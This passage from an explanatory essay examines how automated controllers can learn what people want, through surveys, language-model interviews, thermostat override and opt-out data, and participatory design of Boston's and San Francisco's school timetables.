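A neutral answer can mean that a person finds the images equally good, that she can't decide, or that the question makes no sense to her. A controller should respond differently to each. Removing a pause at a crossing does no harm to residents who are indifferent to it, but it may seriously harm residents who are undecided.

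The pattern of answers in Montréal suggests that problems with the questions often led people to answer neutrally. Neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity, and when the images looked alike, the written prompt behind them was vague, or the criterion depended on things a picture does not show. Mushkani accepts that some may reflect tiredness, but treats neutral answers as a sign that the comparison could not support a firm ranking, and bases a proposal for governing such systems partly on that reading.

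A follow-up question could separate indifference from doubt. Suppose a resident has no preference between keeping the pause and removing it, and the engineer then offers her $5 off her local tax if it is removed. The $5 should decide it if she was indifferent. If she still can't choose, she was in doubt, perhaps because she doesn't know whether her neighbour can cross in time. If the question left out something she needed to know, the engineer can supply it, for example by taking her to the crossing, and ask again.

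### How much twelve people can show

Small samples can support some of these conclusions. One interviewee, whose mother uses a wheelchair, told Mushkani and Koseki, "Even a small flight of stairs means we have to turn around." We don't need a larger survey to establish that stairs block wheelchairs. Interviews like these are a good way to find out what a controller's objective has left out.

Estimating percentages or comparing groups requires far more people. Only two of the 28 interviewees had impaired mobility, and they gave streets an average of about 1.8 for inclusivity, compared with 2.3 among LGBTQ participants. If individuals' averages typically vary by half a point for personal reasons, the average of two people has a standard error of about 0.35, so the gap may reflect those two people rather than everyone with impaired mobility.

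The share of neutral answers is also less certain than Mushkani's 95 per cent interval of 50.2 to 54.5 per cent suggests, because that interval treats the 2,100 comparisons as independent. They came from 25 people, or 84 each if everyone did the same number, and some people will use the middle of a scale more than others. If a tenth of the variation in answers came from such personal differences, the comparisons would give only as much information as about 226 independent ones, and the interval would run from 46 to 59 per cent. Neutral answers would still clearly be very common, but they might not be a majority.

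Street Review trained a model on the twelve raters' scores and applied it to about 45,000 street images. The model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores on photographs held back for testing, which shows that it can predict the twelve raters' scores. The sample is still only twelve people, though, and the result doesn't show that their views represent Montréal's.

### Objections to asking

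The oldest complaint about these methods is that people may not pay what they say they would. A household that says it would pay $20 for fewer power cuts may refuse to pay when the bill arrives. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) found that the median hypothetical valuation was 1.35 times the one people gave when real money was at stake. A correction of that size would lower the $15 for a power cut to about $11. The better remedy is to make one answer binding, for instance by telling households that the company will pick one of their answers at random and carry it out.

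People may also misstate their preferences to get what they want. A driver who expects the survey to decide the length of the pause has reason to exaggerate how much the wait bothers him. A binding yes-or-no vote on one proposal at a fixed price removes that incentive, because voting against one's own preference can only make the result worse. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any rule for picking one will sometimes reward a voter for misstating her preferences, unless one person's preferences always decide the result.

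A deeper worry is that people may have no preference until they are asked. Few have decided what ten seconds at a crossing is worth to them, so the first figure they see may become their anchor. In the LIVS study, most participants favoured the retrained model's images at least slightly, but two who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference. Two people prove little, but taking part may have helped form the preferences that the study then measured.

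Researchers can check whether a survey is creating preferences by giving different people different starting prices and seeing whether their answers follow those prices. Creating preferences is a serious flaw when estimating what people already want, but not necessarily when people are making a decision. Leonia's council voted for its road closures again after learning how they had affected local shops, and that second vote was still genuine even though experience had shaped it.

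The results also depend on who replies. The Montréal team contacted more than 100 organisations and gave priority to people whom planners often overlook, which helps identify needs but makes the results a poor guide to how common those needs are. Random selection gives a better estimate if most of those chosen agree to take part. Weighting can correct for too few elderly people in the sample, but it assumes that the elderly people who replied think like those who didn't. They may not, since the care-home residents who can get to a meeting are also the most likely to manage the crossing.

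### Interviews by language model

Language models could make it cheaper to reach such people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model question people about their preferences in areas such as article recommendations and moral dilemmas. People's answers often predicted their later judgements better than instructions they had written themselves, and the questions raised points they had not thought of. A model could interview every household near a crossing, in whatever language they speak, for very little money.

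Letting the model answer on people's behalf is riskier. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. When the researchers told models to answer as a member of a group, the replies were often closer to what outsiders think of that group than to what its members say. The replies also varied less than real people's answers.

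Models predict people's answers better when they have more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted their answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and political groups than when it had only demographic descriptions. Both studies used models from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better, but this method still requires interviewing each person first.

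The Montréal work supports this. Residents gave more neutral answers about images when GPT-4o had written the prompts than when people had, perhaps because the model's prompts had less local detail. Participants in *WeDesign* (2025), which used an image generator in public consultations, found that it had trouble depicting the needs of people with reduced mobility and handling prompts in two languages.

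An overall accuracy figure can hide a model's errors about small groups. Suppose 950 of a town's 1,000 residents would remove the pause and 50 would keep it. A model that predicts "remove" for everyone is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about all 50 who would keep it. Anyone using simulated answers should check them against real answers from each group that stands to lose. For small groups, it may be easier to ask everyone.

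### When majorities go in circles

Even if everyone answers honestly and fully, the answers may not add up to a single preference. Suppose three voters are choosing among keeping the pause, removing it, and buying a sensor that holds the traffic only while someone is crossing.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-home resident, who distrusts sensors | Pause | Sensor | Removal |
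| Commuter | Sensor | Removal | Pause |
| Taxpayer, who hates new spending | Removal | Pause | Sensor |

The resident and the taxpayer prefer the pause to the sensor, the resident and the commuter prefer the sensor to removal, and the commuter and the taxpayer prefer removal to the pause. Whichever option the town chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They give great power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the town first votes between the pause and the sensor and then puts the winner against removal, removal wins. If it starts with the sensor and removal, the pause wins.

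Cycles need not be common. With three voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, they occur about 6 per cent of the time. They cannot occur if the options lie along a line, such as pauses of 0, 5 or 10 seconds, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The sensor does not fit on this line because it also raises the question of how much to spend.

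A choice experiment would hide the cycle, because the logit model gives each option a single score, and single scores cannot represent a cycle. If an analyst fitted the model to these three voters' choices between pairs, it would give the pause, the sensor and removal the same score. The town would appear indifferent, although every voter has a definite first choice.

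## Overrides and opt-outs in electricity demand

People who let an electricity company control their thermostat can object without waiting for a survey or a vote. If the company cuts back their air conditioning on a hot evening, they can press a button to turn it back up. A company that logs these presses has a record of decisions by the people affected. Evenings when nobody presses the button are harder to interpret.

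An override, such as pressing a button, cancels one automatic adjustment. An opt-out removes a person from a programme in which a company enrolled them by default. Many thermostat studies use "opt-out" for both.

### What happens during a thermostat event

Thermostat programmes are a form of demand response, in which electricity users are paid or instructed to cut or shift their use when supply is tight. In Colorado, Xcel Energy gives customers bill credits for letting it adjust their thermostats on a limited number of summer days. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse of the 2020 season, when Xcel called 15 events (periods of thermostat adjustment), each lasting four or six hours.

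Suppose an enrolled household normally keeps its home at 75°F (24°C). Before an event in 2020, many thermostats would lower the setpoint, or target temperature, to 73°F for two hours. This precooling stores some coolness in the building. The setpoint then rises to 79°F and the air conditioner stops. When the house warms to 79°F, the air conditioner starts again, but it uses less power than it would to hold 75°F. The household can override these changes by adjusting the setpoint. When the event ends, the setpoint returns to 75°F and the air conditioner runs hard to cool the house back down. Because of this rebound, or snapback, the event saves less electricity over the whole day than at the peak.

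The company's objective is to lower the load during those few hours, so every override counts as a shortfall. Guidehouse surveyed customers after three of the events. Only 44 per cent knew there had been one, and 44 per cent of those said they had overridden it, or about 20 per cent of all respondents. So about seven in ten of the people who did not override did not know there was an event. (The share who knew may be even lower, because 13 of 83 people surveyed after a day without an event said there had been one.) Some of these people were probably out, and others may not have minded the warmth enough to notice it. The lack of an override is some evidence that the event did them little harm, but it does not show that they considered the event and accepted it.

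### The effort of pressing a button

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, tested how much it matters whether people have to act. With a large Canadian electricity company, they recruited about 1,000 households for 17 months. Each household had three or four events a month at random times, each lasting three hours, with notices 21 hours and 2 hours ahead. A household could earn 1 to 3 Canadian dollars by cutting its use during an event, or up to 6 dollars in some evening events.

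| Programme | How the household cut its use | Average cut |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Turned things down by hand | 5.3% |
| Tech | Used an app to control heating, hot water or a car charger | 4.8% |
| Central | Did nothing, because the company controlled the same devices; could override in the app | 26.3% |

The app made almost no difference as long as people had to use it themselves. Roughly doubling the rewards had no detectable effect either.

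Households may have welcomed central control because it saved them effort. They had joined a programme to save electricity, and few people care whether a car charges at six in the evening or at nine. Data from the app support this view. On event days, households under central control cut their use by about 25 per cent when they opened the app, which contained the override button, and by about 22 per cent when they didn't. If many of them had been opening the app to cancel the event, the cut would probably have been smaller on the days they opened it.

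But inertia can also be mistaken for consent. Most households in the Tech programme did not take a small step that would have earned them a dollar or more. If cancelling an event takes about as much effort, many households under central control would also have put up with a dollar's worth of discomfort. The comparison isn't exact, because discomfort prompts people to act in a way that a missed reward does not. Still, we would expect few overrides both from people who like the arrangement and from people who mildly dislike it.

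### Enrolment by default

The same problem arises when a company decides who starts out in a programme. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) studies an experiment in which the public electricity utility in Sacramento, California, tried two new price plans from 2011 to 2013. One charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the usual price, for three hours on twelve days each summer. The other charged 27 cents from 4 to 7 p.m. every summer weekday. Both were slightly cheaper than the standard plan the rest of the time.

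The utility invited some randomly chosen households to join a plan with new prices, and about 20 per cent did. It enrolled others automatically, with the option to leave. Fewer than 5 per cent left before the new prices began, and about nine in ten of those who had not moved house were still enrolled at the end of the second summer. Because the groups were alike at the start, the difference in their enrolment rates shows how many households would neither join nor leave on their own. These households, which Fowlie and colleagues call passive, made up more than 70 per cent of the sample.

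In a simple model of the choice, b is what a household expects to gain from the new plan and s is the effort of switching, both in dollars. The household opts in if b is greater than s, opts out if b is less than −s, and otherwise keeps the plan it has. If s is $10, the model fits the results when b is normally distributed with a mean of $3.53 and a standard deviation of $7.73. In that case, 20 per cent of households would opt in, 4 per cent would opt out, and 76 per cent would keep whichever plan they had. On these assumptions, staying enrolled shows only that a household doesn't expect to lose more than $10.

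Fowlie and colleagues also used earlier meter readings to estimate what each household would pay under the new prices if it did not change its habits. They found almost no link between these estimates and whether households enrolled. By this estimate, 48 per cent of the households that opted out of the 75-cent plan would have saved money on it. They may have had other reasons to leave, such as worry about a very high price on a hot day, but we can't assume that people who opt out have calculated what they would pay.

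The default seems to have done most people little harm. Among passive households on the 75-cent plan, the reduction in use during the expensive hours was more than a third as large as among households that had chosen to join, and their average response grew in the second summer. Their summer bills fell by a little under $4.50 a month. When the utility surveyed participants at the end, fewer than 7 per cent disagreed that they wanted to stay on their plan. However, only 26 per cent of the default group answered, and the least attentive households were probably the least likely to reply.

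Fowlie and colleagues argue that it was reasonable for households to ignore the choice, since making it carefully would have been worth at most about $31 to the average household over two years. They add that customers trusted the Sacramento utility and may have taken the default as a recommendation. Either way, the high enrolment rate is a poor measure of support. The same default could keep most households on a plan that made them slightly worse off, because few people would go to $10 worth of trouble to avoid losing $5.

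### Rejected signals and precooling

A thermostat can also fail to respond even when nobody has objected to the event. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test by the energy company Olivine and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Between 2023 and 2025, Olivine ran 54 events in 63 Californian homes, using two brands of thermostat.

Some thermostats rejected the signal before the event could make anyone uncomfortable. This happened when the thermostat was off or in heating mode, and probably also when owners of one brand had fixed the temperature with a permanent hold. Nearly all the homes that kept rejecting signals belonged to people who adjusted their smart thermostat by hand, like an ordinary one. These homes consistently used less electricity than the homes that responded, although in a log they would look like the least cooperative participants.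 One participant routinely switched the thermostat off when the house did not need cooling, which saves electricity but also blocks the controller.

When Olivine compared summer days with and without precooling, fewer thermostats completed the event on precooled days, and overrides rose slightly. Utilities' reports often say instead that precooling prevents overrides by keeping people comfortable. In Olivine's comparison, most overrides came after the setpoint had gone up, and people tended to set the temperature about a degree beyond where it had been before the event. Interviewees said they felt the heat more after a cool spell, and one complained of a "larger than typical temperature swing", even though the setpoint during events was the same with and without precooling. The sample is too small to be conclusive. But if the result holds, some people override because they object to how the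 company ran the event, and a controller would be wrong to treat their overrides as refusals to save power.

In spring 2025, Olivine tried to follow electricity prices more closely by sending thermostats a new setpoint every hour. Participants received up to seven notifications in an event, and thermostats rejected more signals than in any other season. No thermostat completed all the signals on any test day. Bourg and colleagues attribute this partly to notification fatigue and left the season out of their savings estimates. Hourly control might have saved more money if participants had tolerated it.

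### Removing the people who override

Utilities' own programmes may report fewer overrides partly because, as Bourg and colleagues point out, they remove customers who override often or save little.

If 800 of a programme's 1,000 households override one event in twenty and the other 200 override every other event, the overall override rate would be 14 per cent, close to the 14.8 per cent that Sarran and colleagues (2021) found in California for 2019. If the company removes those 200 households, the rate falls to 5 per cent, although nobody is more comfortable. The average saving per household rises by about a tenth, because 95 per cent of the remaining households complete each event, compared with 86 per cent before. But the total saving falls, because about 100 of the removed households used to complete each event.

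A controller that learns only from the remaining 800 households would overestimate how well people tolerate events, and it might then call longer ones. Longer events would cause more overrides, the company would remove more households, and the recorded override rate would fall again. The removed households might include night workers who sleep in the afternoon, people with an illness that heat makes worse, and families in badly insulated homes.

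A company may reasonably stop paying customers who hardly ever take part. When it judges how well people tolerate its events, though, it should still count overrides by those customers and by people who leave on their own. It should also publish the override rate for everyone who enrolled that season.

### Few overrides in Ontario

*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with the thermostat maker Ecobee in Ontario, where more than 90 per cent of households pay prices that vary with the time of day. In August 2019 Ecobee encouraged a random group of owners to turn on a feature that cools the house in advance, then raises the thermostat setting from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., when electricity costs most. The feature cut the air conditioner's running time in those hours by about 44 minutes, or 88 per cent. By the study's measure,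 it moved indoor temperatures only about a quarter of a degree Fahrenheit further from what people preferred.

Overrides occurred on about 5 per cent of summer days across all 2,133 households in the study, with and without the feature. Most people clearly knew how to override, since 77 per cent did so at least once. The gap between the actual and preferred temperature rose sharply just before an override, which suggests people were responding to discomfort. Few households turned the feature off later. Together, these findings are much better evidence that people were content than a low override rate alone would be.

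The extra discomfort was concentrated in the homes where people were usually in during the day, about a third of the sample. In the other homes, there may have been no override simply because nobody was home.

Brandon and colleagues (2022) had less encouraging results with an earlier generation of smart thermostats. According to Blonz and colleagues, customers who paid the same price at all hours overrode the settings in ways that undermined the expected savings. Prices may explain part of the difference, because a household in Ontario that accepted a warmer afternoon avoided the day's highest rate. But this saved the household less than 30 Canadian cents a day, and the thermostats also differed. A utility should therefore be wary of using one programme's override rate to predict another's.

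### Sorting homes by how long they keep saving

Sacramento's utility now runs a thermostat programme with more than 30,000 participants. The savings shrink as a demand-response event goes on, because heat seeps in until the air conditioner has to restart, and because some people get too hot and override the thermostat (Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, 2026).

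The utility wants steady savings because it can count a programme towards its required reserves only at the level saved in the programme's weakest hour. For an event on 22 August 2025, it grouped homes by how many hours they had kept saving in earlier events, and started the groups at different times. Homes that had stopped saving after two hours went into a two-hour group, while those that had always saved to the end could still be assigned the full three hours.

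A short response can mean discomfort or a leaky house. Suppose it is 100°F outside and the setpoint rises from 75°F to 79°F. If a house gains heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures, the air conditioner restarts after

hours = τ × ln((100 − 75) / (100 − 79)) ≈ 0.17 × τ

where τ, in hours, is larger for a house that warms more slowly. A leaky house with a τ of 6 will reach 79°F in about an hour, and a well-insulated one with a τ of 18 in about three. Holding 79°F takes about 16 per cent less cooling than holding 75°F, so the leaky house still saves a little after the first hour. In a household's irregular meter readings, however, that may be hard to tell from no saving at all. A well-insulated house whose occupants override after an hour could look much the same.

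The thermostat's record of setpoint changes could distinguish a leaky house, which needs insulation, from an uncomfortable household, which may need a smaller rise in temperature. Some homes will need both, since a leaky house spends more of the event at 79°F.

A two-hour event suits both kinds of home fairly well. The greater risk is to people who endure the heat for the full three hours because they don't know how to override or are worried about the bill. They look like ideal participants under this method, so they will keep getting the longest events.

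Staggering the start times also brought the utility little benefit. Homes in the staggered groups saved an average of 0.50 kilowatts in their weakest hour, the same as homes that all started together. Over the whole event, they saved less, averaging 0.61 kilowatts compared with 0.80. The comparison is rough because the utility did not randomly choose which homes started together.

### The Colorado lockout

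According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Xcel Energy removed the override for 22,000 customers on 30 August 2022, and they lost control of their thermostats for hours while outdoor temperatures climbed into the 90s. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F. Some customers said on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

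Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, blamed the lockout on an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. He said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override their thermostats. He stressed that the programme was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. The Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers' thermostats over 'energy emergency'* (2022) describes emergencies as an exception to the usual right to override. Talarico told Denver7 that he had no idea the company could lock him out.

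Both men may be right, since Guidehouse had already found that many customers misunderstood the programme. Over half of the new participants it surveyed in 2020 expected a rise of two or three degrees, but the actual rise was four. Guidehouse also drafted plainer wording that told customers they could adjust their setpoint "at any time" and did not mention emergencies, so anyone who joined on that understanding would have agreed to the events but not to the lock.

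The lock probably saved much less power than the number of customers suggests, because most of them would have left their thermostats alone anyway. If a fifth would have overridden, as in the 2020 surveys, and each of those homes saved one kilowatt, the lock added 4.4 megawatts, about what 1,500 central air conditioners draw. All of that extra saving came from people who wanted their cooling back. Because the lock blocked their overrides, a controller trained on the log would have no record of their objections on one of the most difficult days the programme had faced.

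A company can reasonably suspend overrides if the likely alternative is a blackout, which would also cut off people who never joined the programme. Some people in Guidehouse's focus groups said they would put up with more discomfort to help prevent one. But the company should tell customers when they enrol that this could happen, and try voluntary measures first if there is time. The suspension should end when the shortage does, and anyone who is ill or whose home is dangerously hot should still be able to override. Capping the thermostat setpoint does not guarantee a safe home, because a weak air conditioner may not be able to hold that temperature.

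In August 2025, during another hot spell, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked its customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher and wait until after 10 p.m. to use large appliances. The City of Evans' *Xcel Energy encouraging power conservation amidst heat wave* notes that this could reduce the risk of rotating power cuts. Such an appeal applies to all customers, including those without a smart thermostat, and leaves the decision to them, but the company can't know in advance how much power it will save.

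### What makes an override informative

Whether a household overrides an event is good evidence of what it wants only if the household knows about the event, can cancel it easily and loses nothing else by doing so. The evidence is more useful if the company also records the household's reason. The same conditions apply to opting out of a whole programme.

Notice has to reach people before the event and explain how to cancel. Of the Xcel customers Guidehouse surveyed after the 2020 season, only 21 per cent said they had learned of events in advance through the thermostat's app, and the company did not send the email notices its website offered. The effect of a notice also fades over time. In Sacramento's pricing experiment, a reminder before the second summer had a statistically significant effect on how many default customers left, as we would expect if some had forgotten they were enrolled.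 But more notices are not always better, as Olivine's hourly messages showed. It seems sensible to send one the day before and another shortly before the event, as in the Canadian experiment.

A company can test whether cancelling is easy enough by adding a one-tap cancel button to the notice for a random half of its customers. If 5 per cent override with or without the button, effort was probably not stopping the others. If the rate rises to 20 per cent with the button, much of the silence among customers without it was inertia. A company could also ask a random sample to choose yes or no before an event, with no default, and compare their answers with what other customers do.

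Penalties include removal from the programme, the loss of an annual credit and a higher price during events. Some participants in Sacramento's thermostat programme pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events, in return for lower prices at other times. Running a 3-kilowatt air conditioner for two hours would add $3 to the bill. A household that overrides anyway probably has a strong reason, so a price can make an override more informative, but it also makes the lack of an override less informative, especially in a poor household, which may bear a great deal of heat to avoid spending $3. Participants on this plan saved 34 per cent more than the others. Liddell and colleagues caution that this may reflect who joined, since the utility had mostly recruited customers whose habits already suited the plan.

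Knowing why customers cancel helps a company decide what to change. Xcel had a reason on file for roughly 300 cancellations in 2020, but most were uninformative. Ten were discomfort, eight a misunderstanding of the programme and two a dislike of precooling. The cancel screen could offer a short list of reasons. "Too hot" might call for a smaller temperature change, "someone is ill" for an exemption, "I didn't expect this" for better notice and "I don't want the company to control my thermostat" for an easy way to leave. Answering should be optional, because requiring it would make overriding harder.

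A controller still has to assume something about how people make mistakes. Assuming that people will press an obvious, free button when they are uncomfortable is much safer than assuming that everyone who does nothing is content.

### Why household overrides cannot express a collective choice

An override shows, at most, what one household wants for itself during one event. A town may view the whole programme quite differently.

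Suppose a town has 1,000 households. Each household that completes an event suffers $2 worth of discomfort and saves $5 in power costs, and all the households share the savings equally. If everyone takes part, each household ends up $3 better off. But a household that overrides avoids the $2 of discomfort and gives up only half a cent, its own share of the $5. Everyone therefore has a reason to override events that they would all vote to keep. If a controller counted only overrides, the town would appear to oppose the programme.

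A town can also oppose a programme that hardly anyone overrides. Its residents might object to a company controlling their homes at all, or prefer to pay for a battery so that nobody has to give up cooling at dinner time. No single event may be bad enough to cancel, and cancelling one would not get them a battery or change the company's powers. Residents also can't use the override button to move events from six o'clock to eight or choose which neighbourhood goes first.

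Not everyone has an override button. Participants in Xcel's programme tended to have higher incomes and live in single-family homes, so their overrides are weak evidence of what tenants with a window fan would want. If participants override so often that the company has to cut power to whole districts, people who never had a button will lose power too.

A town that wants a battery, later events or a limit on the company's control has to make that choice collectively and build it into the controller's objective and constraints.

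## Letting residents help write the objective

A town that wants later thermostat events or a shared battery has to get that preference into the controller's instructions. Participatory design gives the people affected by a system a part in deciding what it is for and how it works, but how much say they get varies widely. In 1969, the American planning official Sherry Arnstein ranked such schemes in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top.

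In consultation, officials ask residents for their views and then decide alone. In co-design, residents help to draft the options or the rules, but officials still choose. Residents share in the decision only if they hold votes or a veto, so that officials cannot go ahead without them. Any of these can happen at each stage of the control loop. For the crossing outside the care home, the questions would be:

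| Stage | What residents could help decide |
|---|---|
| Objective | Does time spent waiting on foot count at all? |
| Weights | How many hours in a car is an hour at the kerb worth? |
| Constraints | What is the longest anyone should wait for a green? |
| Operation | Who may hold the traffic for a slow walker? |
| Review | Who can end a trial, and on what evidence? |

Giving residents a say at one stage may achieve little if they have no say at an earlier one. If they can vote on the maximum wait but the objective counts only vehicles, the controller will raise the wait to that limit when traffic is heavy.

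*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes software that uses community feedback to choose its goals and surveys to weight them. In a district where the changes would affect more than 50,000 students, the software found boundaries that would better mix students from richer and poorer families and make transport more efficient.

### Boston's school timetable

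Boston also asked the public about its goals when it set out to change its school hours, but it had to withdraw the resulting schedule within weeks. The city's public schools spent more than a tenth of a $1 billion budget on transport. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so the district staggered their start times. A 1990 policy set these at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30 and required schools to rotate through them every five years.

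*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that the rotation never happened. Most schools kept the hours they got in 1990. By 2017, 74 per cent of high school students started before 8:00, although medical research links early starts to poor health in teenagers. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. The city had deliberately chosen a rotation but, through neglect, ended up with a fixed timetable that favoured some families over others.

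The three researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already won a competition to redesign the district's bus routes. Their software cut the fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The district also used their methods to choose school start times.

It had begun to explore new hours in autumn 2016, before the fleet cut, by surveying parents and staff. They scored start times at 15-minute intervals from 7:00 to 9:30 on a scale of 1 to 7. Because some people give high scores to everything, the analysts rescaled each person's answers so that their favourite time counted as 1 and their least favourite as 0.

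Rescaling also hides how much people care. Suppose one parent would lose her job if the start were early, so she gives 7:15 a 1 and 8:30 a 7. Another mildly prefers the early start and gives 7:15 a 5 and 8:30 a 4. If these are each parent's highest and lowest scores, the raw averages are 3 for 7:15 and 5.5 for 8:30, but the two times tie after rescaling.

The district gave up on maximising this score for other reasons. Parents disagreed even within a single school, and each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses. It turned instead to four aims drawn from a public engagement process. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, better hours for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower transport costs, with the savings going to classrooms. It also wanted to pursue all four fairly. The software looked for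 the timetable with the lowest value of

total cost = η₁c₁ + η₂c₂ + η₃c₃ + …

where each c measures how badly a timetable does on one aim, and each η is the weight on that aim. Residents were therefore consulted about the objective, but the district set the weights.

The new timetable was a great improvement by its own measures. Only 6 per cent of high school students would start before 8:00, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. The district expected to put up to $18 million into classrooms. The school committee approved the change unanimously on 6 December 2017, according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*.

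### What the four aims left out

None of the four aims penalised a very early finish. An elementary school that closed at 1:15 met the four o'clock target as well as one that closed at 3:45. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) explains that, with high schools starting later, the district had to move elementary schools earlier to hold down the cost of buses. Some would have started at 7:15 and closed at 1:15. Russell predicts this behaviour when an objective omits a variable that people care about.

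The software could have prevented it. In their technical appendix, Bertsimas and colleagues list a penalty for departing from a school's current hours among the possibilities they explored with the district. The penalty's form matters as much as its size. Suppose one timetable moves a single school by 135 minutes, and another moves nine schools by 15 minutes each. A penalty on total minutes would be the same for both, but one that squares each school's change would be nine times as large for the first (18,225 against 2,025), steering the software away from extreme changes.

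Parents noticed the extreme changes at once. Of the city's 125 schools, 105 would have new hours (WBUR, 2017). Some would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, and families with several children faced up to three bus schedules, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). More than 8,000 people signed a petition.

Parents also told the district that ending school earlier would leave them paying for after-school care. If so, part of the promised saving was a cost that the plan moved from the district to households, whose expenses the algorithm did not count.

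At least one change seemed to contradict the plan's aims. The Henderson school teaches medically fragile pupils, and the district had promised to make exceptions for schools like it. In WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times Parents Push Back* (2017), parents ask why a high school with such pupils would open much earlier.

No one had consulted the teenagers either, although the plan was meant to protect their sleep, according to Citizens for Public Schools' *Statement on Boston Public Schools Start Times to Boston School Committee*. When a youth programme surveyed three dozen students, all of them opposed the plan. A later finish could stop them from collecting younger siblings or getting to jobs that their families relied on. Three dozen students from one programme cannot represent a city, but they identified a problem that the sleep research would not reveal.

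On 22 December, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he wrote that the changes had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

### A bad objective or threatened advantages?

Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, first co-signed a newspaper article that blamed this failure on what city officials had asked the algorithm to do. He then met the MIT team, who showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a school system where about 15 per cent of families were. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito instead argues that many of the changes went against privileged families, who fought to keep their good hours, while families who liked the plan paid less attention.

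The teachers' union gave this account some support. It welcomed the withdrawal but said the decision would be hard on schools that finished after 4:10 and on families who had been pleased with later high school starts.

However, a photograph shows only who came to a protest, and many of those who stood to lose may have been at work. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two other groups opposed the plan. Their statement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, says that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. Without a comparison with the old timetable, that figure does not prove that these pupils would be worse off. The district had checked that changes fell evenly across racial groups, but the organisations argue more convincingly that a parent in a low-wage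 job with fixed shifts has more trouble with a 1:15 finish than a parent who can work from home.

All three groups supported later high school starts in their statement, so they were not defending the old hours. After the withdrawal, the NAACP branch and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights repeated that support in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*.

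The district lacked data that might have settled the matter. Fewer people answered the survey at schools with more disadvantaged pupils, and Bertsimas and colleagues concede that the survey could not show whether richer and poorer households wanted different hours for their younger children. The district was therefore promising fairness to poorer families without knowing which hours suited them.

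Both explanations are probably right about different families. Privileged opposition doesn't explain the 1:15 finishes, which would have been a defect even if nobody had protested. But a better objective would not have ended the protests, because some schools have to start early as long as schools share buses, and families with good hours could still have lost them.

Ito also believes that most parents would have accepted the timetable if they had understood its purpose, but nobody tested this. The public had discussed broad aims, and families learned what those aims meant for their own school only when the decision was nearly final. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a research proposal on school zones, describes this as typical. Officials ask people for preferences before showing them any feasible plan, which limits the public's influence. A draft timetable, published months before the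 vote, would have shown families the early finishes while the district could still add a constraint.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

Some of the researchers who had worked with Boston later helped San Francisco change its school hours, which Boston had failed to do. The researchers wrote a faster algorithm and connected it to a spreadsheet. Officials could tick a constraint, such as aligned finishing times for neighbouring schools, and see the best timetables that satisfied it (UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules*). According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, all 133 schools changed their hours in 2021, and the district saves more than $5 million a year on transport.

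In a survey a year later, most elementary school parents and staff who replied seemed to approve. A student research poster from Georgia Tech reports an average satisfaction score of 3.26 among families, described there as more satisfied than not. The average was 3.41 among Asian families and 2.98 among African American families.

The interactive design succeeded, but policymakers used the spreadsheet and residents had no vote. A new state law was also about to require later starts, so not every school could keep its old hours. San Francisco's experience suggests that officials make better choices when they can see the consequences quickly, but it provides less evidence about what happens when residents choose.

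### Models that vote

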